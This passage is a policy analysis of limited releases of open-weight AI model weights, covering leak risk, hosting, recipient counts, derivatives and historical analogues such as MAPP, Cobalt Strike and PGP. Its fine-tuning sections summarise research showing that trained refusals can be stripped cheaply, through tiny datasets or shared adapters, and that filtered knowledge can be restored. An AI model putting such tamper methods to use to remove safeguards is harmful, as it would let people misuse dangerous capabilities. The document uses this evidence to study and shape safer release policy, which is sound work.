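Marks can still deter recipients who know about them, and a developer can exclude a leaker from its next release. But a mark only identifies whose copy leaked, and that recipient may not be responsible. If a thief steals a university's copy and posts it, the mark points to the university. The developer may never learn about the theft if the thief doesn't post the file, because it has nothing to examine.

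### Secured hosting

The surest way to prevent a recipient from leaking weights is not to give it a usable copy. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered an API or a "sandbox", a restricted environment on Meta's own machines. Researchers could have run experiments on the model there, and perhaps fine-tuned it and inspected its internal workings, without receiving the weights. This would suit many academic projects, but not a hospital that can't send patient records to Meta.

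Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data from the owner of the machine, could help the hospital. It would work roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital, which can't read them.
2. A chip in the hospital's server produces a signed report of the software it is running.
3. The developer's system checks the report and, if the software is approved, sends the key to the chip.
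4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory. Patient records go in and answers come out, but the weights stay there.

The hospital can use the model without showing its records to the developer or seeing the developer's weights. The idea is practical because Nvidia has built support for it into its data-centre chips since the H100, which it announced in 2022.

Confidential computing protects well against careless copying, but less well against an expert with physical access to the machine and plenty of time. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys. A hospital is unlikely to try this, but a spy or a determined employee might.

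Hosting also leaves a model partly exposed. Hugging Face told NTIA that attackers can extract some information about a model through its API. This is much slower and less useful than copying the file.

A simpler defence is to limit how fast data can leave the network. Sending a terabyte takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives security staff time to notice. Larger models take longer to send, so the limit protects them better. Quantising the weights would shorten the transfer, and the limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying them out on a disk.

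### RAND's security levels

The research organisation RAND set out what strong protection would involve in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It identified 38 ways to attack a developer and proposed five security levels, defined by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
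| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations |

RAND wrote mainly for companies that develop leading AI models, but the levels are just as useful for judging recipients. The Miqu leaker worked for an authorised customer, so Mistral would have needed its customers to reach level 3, and most ordinary businesses probably don't. A university laboratory where students keep copies on laptops would struggle to reach level 2. If a developer is at level 4 and one of its recipients is at level 1, an attacker will target the recipient.

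Even the developers have found the higher security levels difficult to reach. RAND thought that protection against the most capable states would take years of further work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated a stricter security standard that included limits on data leaving its systems, but the standard was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the best-resourced state attackers. A developer can't reasonably expect thousands of recipients to provide a level of protection that a company whose business depends on its weights doesn't claim.

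RAND also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to the weights. For a model that states would try to steal, this advice allows perhaps a few hosts with exceptional security, through which many users could use the model. It is hard to reconcile with giving the weights to 10,000 organisations, however carefully the developer chooses them.

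## Fine-tuning by recipients

The number of recipients doesn't reflect how the model may change after release, since anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them. In a tier of 50, a hospital might train the model to write discharge letters, a software company might train it on the company's own code, and another recipient might remove its safeguards.

Only one recipient has to remove a model's safeguards, because an altered copy is as easy to pass on as the original. NTIA warned that this limits the value of built-in safeguards. If removing them costs $80 and 10,000 people use the altered version, the cost is less than a cent per person. How dangerous the circulating versions become therefore depends on the most skilled and determined holder, since everyone else can use that holder's version without the same skill.

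Recipients can sometimes share their fine-tuning changes without sharing the model, because fine-tuning can store those changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, that works only with the original weights. If one recipient in a tier of 10,000 published an adapter that removed the safeguards, the other 9,999 could start using it the same day, without any leak of the original weights or increase in the number of holders.

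How much fine-tuning by recipients matters depends on whether a model's safeguards survive it. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or they can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. Recipients can easily remove refusals, but restoring missing knowledge is harder. Recent studies suggest that even this can take few resources.

### Trained refusals

In the classic 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They used ten training examples and spent less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes also weakened the refusals, but by less.

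Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had defences added, against nine kinds of tampering. The researchers scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. They counted only versions that had lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model is of little use to a criminal if it has lost most of its knowledge.

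All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. None had more than about 8 billion weights, but preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results. One defence, called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering, so a developer would lose much of what made the model worth releasing.

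Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. One reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Even if such defences do little to stop a recipient who wants to remove the safeguards, they could be useful in a tier of trusted recipients, because people also damage safeguards by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that well-meaning users may not notice the damage, since standard tests often miss it.

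A regulator should be wary of durability claims that independent researchers haven't checked. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, research on defences often reports that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attacked the same defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

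### Knowledge the model never learned

Information is hard to extract from a model that wasn't trained on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, and in one version a program then checked some of the flagged documents to avoid discarding harmless ones. The stricter filter, which skipped this check, removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The checking program used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

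The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with fairly harmless questions on topics related to biological weapons, such as virology. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered model, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't suffer.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge that had been left out of their training. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose only protection was added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid protections added after training.

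The barrier looks much lower when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not very many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more.

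They expect the dataset to be the harder part. The one they used has 24,453 documents and came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They think an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and hire experts, and that truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. This is plausible, but the dataset, like the fine-tuning, has to be done only once. After someone has shared it, the next attacker again has to pay only $100.

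Filtering also didn't stop the models from answering questions about biological threats when they were given a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Adding a safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model, so the danger is greatest when the model saves its user from having to know what to look for.

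The result has other limitations. The models were small, had no training as chatbots, and were weaker than the best open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions are a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for dispositions. Models trained without toxic text can still learn to be abusive, because that takes no special information.

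### Cheaper to undo, or harder?

Studies from 2026 differ on how much protection filtering can provide. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested it on protein language models. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, the effects of a mutation. Developers usually publish the weights, and as a precaution they have excluded virus data from some models' training.

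The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses, but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all the lost ability. The computing cost $47 to $79 for the largest model and almost nothing for the smallest. The data was also easy to obtain in this case, because the proteins came from a public database.

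Other work suggests that developers can make knowledge harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They report that this does less damage to the model's other abilities and becomes more effective as models grow. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text and, at regular intervals during training, also used some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting medical writing.

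They measured durability by how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model as good at predicting such writing as a model trained on everything. Here are their results for the smallest and largest models, in millions of tokens:

| Safeguard | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Removing tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Removing documents, then suppressing the knowledge after training | 0.17 | 0.15 |
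| Removing documents and suppressing the knowledge during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training made the largest model about 20 times as hard to restore as removing documents alone did. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model, so it seems to grow with size, although Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for the largest. The largest model trained with suppression also stayed worse than the filtered one at answering medical questions, even after the attack continued well past the point in the table.

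Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 17 novels' worth of text. It isn't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured answers to questions about biological threats. Kimi K2 has about a thousand times as many weights as the largest model in this experiment, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also ask how dangerous the model would be without a safeguard, instead of how long the safeguard would last. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to make the model as harmful as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

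The model's refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities were unharmed. The researchers then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. The two scored about the same on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk. The altered model also scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an existing open model. Training in cybersecurity made little difference. The model failed every exercise that simulated an attack on a whole network unless the researchers gave it hints.

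OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. This finding contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The test is much more informative than asking an unaltered model whether it will help build a weapon. But OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their training data was limited, their software tools were simple, and they didn't try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. However, they also hadn't fine-tuned the rival open models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

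OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss. The study's researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without these cuts, and found no effect. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do. A developer could truthfully describe a model as "filtered" after either measure, so a regulator would need to see test results.

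Few developers have published adversarial fine-tuning tests. *Open Technical Problems* identifies no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer reported such tests from before its release. The gpt-oss result can't replace tests of newer models. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

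### What this means for the size of a tier

If a model's only safeguards are trained refusals, its developer should choose recipients as though the model had no safeguards. The refusals may stop a hospital employee from getting dangerous instructions by accident, but they barely protect against a recipient who wants to remove them. The tier's safety then depends on whether the developer chose recipients who won't misuse the model or pass it on, which is much easier to judge for 50 than for 10,000.

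A larger tier of recipients is easier to justify if the model never learned the dangerous material. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data did not restore that material, and a casual misuser probably won't assemble a specialised dataset. But needing $100 and a dataset won't stop a government or a well-funded criminal group. The barrier is even weaker for biological models whose missing data anyone can download, so filtering alone is a poor reason to give those models to thousands more recipients.

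A regulator could ask developers to report the cost of restoring the filtered knowledge, including the cost of the data, and have an independent party check the figure. A report that "an outside team restored the model's virology knowledge for $80 in a day" is much more informative than one that only calls the model "filtered". The figure would need updating as computing gets cheaper and datasets spread.

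If a worst-case test shows that even the most dangerous version a well-funded attacker could produce by fine-tuning adds little to what people can already do, there is no strong safety reason to stop at 10,000 recipients. If that version adds a lot, the developer needs to know whether any recipient has the skill, money and motive to produce it. There may be no such recipient in a tier of 50 small hospitals, but there probably is one in a tier of 10,000 organisations. If the weights leak from either tier, people outside it may have the skill that the recipients lack.

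A developer could also give different versions to different tiers. Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, so that the developer can later delete that part. Vetted vaccine researchers might get the complete model while thousands of others get the reduced one. Each version would need its own recipient count, and a single leak of the complete version would defeat the purpose of reducing the other.

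Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a developer may open a model further only after showing that it can do so safely. These tiers fit the evidence on fine-tuning better than tiers based on the number of recipients, since the same 10,000 recipients could be an acceptable risk with one model and a reckless one with another.

### Derivative models

Fine-tuning also makes it harder to say which model a recipient has, because popular open-weight models have so many derivatives. In its 2026 review of its platform, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. These figures cover only models posted on Hugging Face, so they leave out those that companies have kept private.

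The number of Qwen derivatives doesn't measure how many parties hold a version of the model, because one enthusiast can post 100 derivatives that nobody downloads, and a single derivative can have a million users. Most derivatives are probably harmless, such as compressed copies or versions adapted to a particular language. But a derivative of a powerful model usually gives its holder most of the original's capabilities.

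People who fine-tune a model and share the result don't always keep the original developer's conditions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traces their family trees. It finds that licences tend to become more permissive as people build one model on another, often in violation of the original's terms. A recipient three steps down the tree may therefore believe that it can share the model with anyone.

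People who receive a derivative should therefore normally count towards the original's threshold. Otherwise, a recipient could change a few weights, call the result a new model and give it to thousands of others without affecting the count. The main argument against counting them is that some derivatives are less dangerous than the original. A company might cut a large model down until it could only sort emails, and it would be unreasonable to treat everyone who received that version as holding a biological threat.

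A reasonable rule would exempt a derivative if its maker could show that it lacked the abilities that made the original worth restricting, and that inexpensive fine-tuning wouldn't restore them. Adding refusals or suppressing some knowledge after training wouldn't be enough, because researchers have quickly undone both. An adapter alone wouldn't count as a copy, because it does nothing without the original weights. Anyone who received a merge of two restricted models would count towards both models' thresholds.

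### The EU's rule for modifiers

Under the European Union's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting how it was trained. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties generally cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out how much computing power the original took, the guidelines use a fixed amount instead.

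The one-third threshold is a sensible way to spare small companies excessive paperwork when they adapt a model. It would be a bad way to identify dangerous changes, because someone could remove every safeguard from a model and remain far below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their attack, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the model. They would have needed about 600 times as much fine-tuning to reach a third.

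The EU rule could still help with counting if a regulator treated any derivative below the rule's line as the same model as the original. Almost every fine-tuned version would then count towards the original's threshold. But a rich recipient could train the model for long enough to cross the line, which would make it legally new and restart the count of recipients at zero. More training usually makes a model more capable, so a fresh count would be least appropriate for these derivatives. They would need to keep counting towards the original's threshold unless they met the exemption for harmless derivatives.

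### Forty recipients

Suppose a developer gives its weights to 40 laboratories under a licence that lets them share derivatives. Each laboratory fine-tunes the model and gives its version to 50 other organisations, and no organisation gets more than one version. This adds 40 × 50 = 2,000 recipients, so 2,040 now hold the model or a version of it, but the developer's list includes only the original 40.

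If each of the 2,000 then adapts its version and shares it with another 50, that adds 100,000 more. The last column of the table assumes that each party has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking whichever version it has:

| Stage | Names on the developer's list | Parties with the model or a version of it | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 40 | 40 | 3.9% |
| Laboratories share their versions | 40 | 2,040 | 87% |
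| Those organisations share theirs | 40 | 102,040 | over 99.9% |

A threshold of 10,000 would never take effect if only the developer's list counted, but it would take effect during the second round of sharing if derivatives counted and someone tracked them. The developer could prevent the problem by forbidding recipients to share derivatives without its approval. Unapproved sharing would then be a leak, and the count would stay at 40 as long as the laboratories complied. But the rule would also stop them from distributing useful versions, which may be why they wanted the weights.

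If the developer allows sharing, it needs recipients' names as well as totals. If all 40 laboratories had shared their versions with the same 50 organisations, only 90 parties would have the model, yet each laboratory would still report 50 recipients. The developer would have to require every recipient to pass names back up the chain, including names from later rounds of sharing.

Some recipients won't report, so a regulator would also need a way to recognise an undeclared derivative. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. These could show that a supposedly new model came from a restricted one, but only if the regulator could obtain the new model's weights.

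## What happened when other technologies were released

Most of the evidence on limited releases of AI models comes from a handful of leaks, but other technologies have longer records. Microsoft gives security firms early details of flaws in its software, and the makers of the security-testing tool Cobalt Strike sell it only to customers they have vetted. In 2011, US officials considered restricting the details of two bird flu experiments to people who needed them. By contrast, the encryption program PGP was released to the public in 1991, as were the files for a 3D-printed pistol in 2013.

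People still discuss these five cases because something went wrong or seemed about to, so they are better evidence of how restrictions fail than of how often.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft releases most of its security patches on one Tuesday each month. Attackers then compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaws that were fixed, and attack customers who haven't installed the patches yet. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), explains that Microsoft set it up in 2008 because security firms were racing attackers to do the same analysis. Member firms get details of the flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that their products can recognise attacks from the first day.

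A member receives a technical description of the flaw, instructions for detecting attacks on it, and often a proof of concept, which is a harmless file or piece of code that triggers the flaw. Microsoft vets applicants, makes them sign a non-disclosure agreement, and forbids them to release their protections before the patch. It also gives members little advance notice in case the information leaks.

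The first known leak came in March 2012. Microsoft had patched a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, and two days later someone published code that could crash unpatched machines. Yunsun Wee, a Microsoft director, wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code's details appeared to match what MAPP members had received. In May, Wee's *MAPP Update* (2012) said that a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its agreement, and announced its removal. Microsoft would not explain how it had identified the company or what exactly DPTech had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. The damage was probably limited, since the patch was already out and the code could not take over a computer.

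A suspected leak in 2021 was more serious. Hackers had been breaking into Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, since early January. On 23 February Microsoft sent some MAPP members proof-of-concept code, and a second wave of attacks began around 28 February. Some of the tools in this wave resembled Microsoft's code, according to SecurityWeek's account of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Microsoft brought the patch forward by a week, to 2 March.

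MAPP had about 80 members at the time, around ten of them Chinese. Only some members had received the code, and Microsoft would not say whether any of those were Chinese. It later emerged that the company suspected at least two Chinese partners of leaking it. A leak from MAPP can't explain the January attacks, which started about seven weeks before Microsoft shared the code, but it could explain how more attackers joined in.

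The 2025 case concerned a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that a researcher demonstrated at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit the flaw on 7 July, a day before the patch. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Dustin Childs, whose organisation ran the Berlin contest, thought the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had used the information to build the attack.

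The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show how much harm any leak did. Hackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies. The Dutch security firm Eye Security saw large-scale attacks begin only on 18 July, ten days after the patch, when attackers had found ways around it. Those attackers could have reached many of the victims without advance notice of the flaws. Microsoft said there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

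In response, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report software flaws to the government, but it did not cap the number of members. China has required such reports since 2021, with a deadline of 48 hours. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted 19 Chinese companies among roughly 100 members, and found that most of the 19 also supplied flaws to a national database run by China's foreign intelligence service. A non-disclosure agreement offers little protection if a member's own government can demand the information, although nobody has shown that this is what happened.

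Under its current rules, Microsoft gives members in these countries general information six hours before the patch. Other members get guidance 24 hours ahead, and those with a good record of sharing data and protecting customers can get it five days ahead. The most trusted members, who join by invitation, help test the guidance. In August 2025 a Microsoft spokesperson said the restricted firms would receive their descriptions only when the patch came out, so the company may have relaxed the rule slightly since.

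Removing Chinese firms altogether would have had a drawback too, because their customers also use Microsoft's software and need protection. Adam Kozy, a security consultant whom The Wire China interviewed, said that having Chinese partners also helps the United States see better what China can do. But he thought nobody had done enough to find out which partners were behaving responsibly.

### Cobalt Strike

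Cobalt Strike lets a company's security testers imitate an intruder. After breaking into a network, they install a small program called Beacon, which receives commands from a server they control. Through Beacon they can explore the network, copy files and install other software, all of which is equally useful to a criminal.

Cobalt Strike's first owner, Strategic Cyber, vetted buyers and charged high fees when it launched the tool in 2012, according to Recorded Future's *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers*. The current owner, Fortra, must also follow US export controls. It makes the trial version worse at evading security software, and the licensed version adds a customer identifier to the files it generates.

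Criminals and government hackers got Cobalt Strike anyway. Some downloaded trial copies and cracked them by removing the built-in restrictions, while others obtained the full version. In November 2022 Google reported finding 34 cracked versions in circulation. They spanned almost the product's whole commercial life, from a version first shipped in November 2012 to one only slightly behind the latest release (The Hacker News, *Google Identifies 34 Cracked Versions*, 2022). Cobalt Strike's makers had conceded in 2021 that people would inevitably misappropriate it from time to time.

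Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links cracked copies to the attacks on Costa Rica's government and Ireland's health service. Criminals also used these copies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft links this ransomware to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The attacks delayed patients' scans and chemotherapy.

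Criminals used cracked copies, but it is hard to know how many attacks would have failed without them. The UK's National Crime Agency argues that illegal copies made ransomware attacks possible for people with little expertise, partly because the legal version comes with guides and training videos. But attackers also had free alternatives, such as Metasploit, an open-source testing tool available since 2003.

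On 31 March 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a healthcare security group to disrupt servers running illegal copies of Cobalt Strike. During one week in June 2024, the National Crime Agency and its partners targeted 690 instances of the software in 27 countries and took down 593 of them (86%). Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in circulation fell by 80% in two years.

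This is a better result than Meta achieved with LLaMA, but the 80% is the company's own figure, and the company didn't explain in its announcement how it counted. Independent data suggest a smaller change. Cobalt Strike made up two-thirds of the control servers that Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, detected for tools of this kind in 2024. Its *2025 Year in Review* puts the share for 2025 at about half. Recorded Future warns that its figures for different years aren't strictly comparable, because it keeps adding tools to its searches. Several rival tools grew, so some attackers may have switched to them.

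The crackdown worked as well as it did because a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike needs a server on the internet, which investigators can find and a hosting company can switch off. Someone can run a language model on their own computer without an internet connection.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads in people. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Wild H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The groups wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should look for in wild strains.

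The US government, which had funded the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government would set up a system to give the full details to people with a legitimate need, such as scientists who monitor flu outbreaks.

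Nobody fixed the number of recipients in advance, because it would depend on how many people needed to know. Fouchier said in an interview that December that he and his colleagues had drawn up a list of well over 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts. He doubted the information would stay secret once more than ten people had it.

Fouchier wanted to publish, so his estimate of ten is not neutral. But his list shows that limiting access to people with a "need to know" can still leave a group of 1,000, even in a specialised field.

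Officials never built the system. In February 2012, 22 experts and officials convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva concluded that it would be too difficult to set up quickly under the many national and international laws that applied. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the US board reviewed revised versions and changed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable dangerous misuse, and that knowing the mutations might help with surveillance. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing, and granted it in April. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

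There is no public evidence that anyone has used either paper to cause harm. The board may still have been right to worry, because the event it feared was always very unlikely but would have been very bad. A government programme might also have used the papers in secret. The case doesn't show whether a group of 1,000 would have kept the details to itself. Editors, reviewers, board members and officials had the manuscripts for several months, and there is no public record of anyone posting them. But Fouchier had already described his main results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so some of the information had spread before the board made its first recommendation.

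### PGP

Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, lets people encrypt messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and peace activist, released it for free in June 1991. He was worried about a Senate bill that called on makers of communications equipment to let the government read messages. He gave copies to friends, one of whom posted the program to Usenet, an early network of internet discussion groups. The friend marked the post "US only" at Zimmermann's request.

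The label had no practical effect. US law at the time treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. But Usenet carried the same posts to computers in many countries, and PGP was soon in use abroad. No one knows how many people got it. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years before the government dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

In 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried a stricter method. It offered a new version from its own server to people who answered a few questions, including whether they were in the United States or Canada. Today this would be called a gated release with automatic approval. Copies appeared overseas almost immediately. Anyone could give the right answers, and a single person with a copy could send it abroad.

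PGP had the good and bad effects that people had predicted. Edward Snowden used it to contact journalists before he revealed the surveillance programme PRISM, and human rights groups have used it to protect witnesses. Criminals have used it too. The Dutch company Ennetcom sold modified phones that sent PGP-encrypted email, and Dutch police said many of its customers were involved in serious crime.

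PGP's release is clearly linked to its spread, but its effect on crime is much less clear. Criminals without PGP could have used other encryption or a code, or met in person. The police also had other ways to get evidence. After they seized Ennetcom's servers in 2016, they recovered keys and read millions of messages.

### The 3D-printed gun

In early May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Someone with a 3D printer could make all the working parts except the firing pin, which was an ordinary nail. The group said people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The US State Department then told it to remove them while officials decided whether it had broken export rules. The group complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

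Police in New South Wales, Australia, printed two Liberators that month. One fired a bullet about 17 centimetres into a block of gel that imitates human tissue, and the other exploded. A person who downloaded the files still had to print the parts, find ammunition and risk injury. The 100,000 downloads did not produce 100,000 working guns, and most downloaders were probably just curious.

Evidence of crime involving 3D-printed guns came slowly. In 2014 a Japanese court sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison for making them, though he hadn't shot anyone. In October 2019 a man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and killed two people nearby carried several home-made guns, some with printed parts. When police arrested a suspect in the December 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, they said he had a partly 3D-printed pistol and a printed silencer.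 Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, collected figures from 20 American cities, where police recovered about 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024.

Very little of this comes directly from the 2013 files. Hobbyists have since published much better designs, such as the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon from 2020 that needs no commercially made gun parts. The Liberator showed that printing a gun was possible and attracted people who wanted to improve on it, so it probably contributed to later crimes. But cheaper printers would have led somebody to try sooner or later. People who can't buy a gun can also make one without a printer. The man who shot former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 built his from metal pipes.

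Posting material online usually frees it from US export controls, but rules written in 2020 made an unusual exception for ready-to-print gun files, which stay controlled even after they are posted. A government could write a similar exception for dangerous model weights without counting recipients.

### Size, weak members and value

Here are the five cases side by side:

| Case | Recipients | Controls | Outcome | Did the release cause it? |
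|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPP | About 80 to 100 security firms | Vetting, non-disclosure agreements, short notice | One confirmed leak, in 2012; suspected leaks in 2021 and 2025 | 2012: yes, according to Microsoft. 2021 and 2025: plausible but unproven |
| Cobalt Strike | Paying customers (number unknown) and people with trial copies | Vetting, high price, export rules, weakened trial | Criminals and states used cracked copies for years | Certain for the spread; unclear how many attacks depended on it |
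| Bird flu papers | Proposed group of perhaps 1,000 experts | Officials considered removing details, then gave up | Full publication in 2012 | No known harm |
| PGP | Anyone | Export law, a "US only" label | Worldwide use, including by criminals | Certain for the spread; effect on crime unclear |
| Liberator files | Anyone; over 100,000 downloads in two days | Order to remove the files after publication | Copies stayed online; printed guns later appeared in crimes | Weak for the 2013 files, because later designs were better |

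The cases don't show that larger groups leak more. Only three involve limited releases, and of those, one was never carried out and another had an unknown number of recipients. MAPP grew from about 80 to 100 members between the two suspected leaks, which is too small a change to learn anything from. In 2021 the code had gone to only part of the membership, so if a member leaked it, that member was one of fewer than 80 recipients.

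We can roughly estimate MAPP's leak rate because we know approximately how many members it had and how long it ran. If it averaged 90 members over the 17 years from 2008 to 2025, that makes 1,530 member-years. The one confirmed leak gives a rate of about 0.07% per member per year, and including the two suspected leaks raises it to about 0.2%. According to the leak formula, a regulator that accepted a 5% chance of a leak each year could allow about 78 recipients at the lower rate and 26 at the higher one. With 10,000 recipients, a leak within the year would be almost certain at either rate.

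This estimate is crude. The true rate could be higher, because Microsoft may have missed some leaks and the early membership may have been smaller. But members received new secrets every month, which gave them many more chances to leak than the holder of a single file would have. Still, MAPP's members were security companies that Microsoft had vetted and could expel, so thousands of less carefully chosen organisations seem unlikely to do better.

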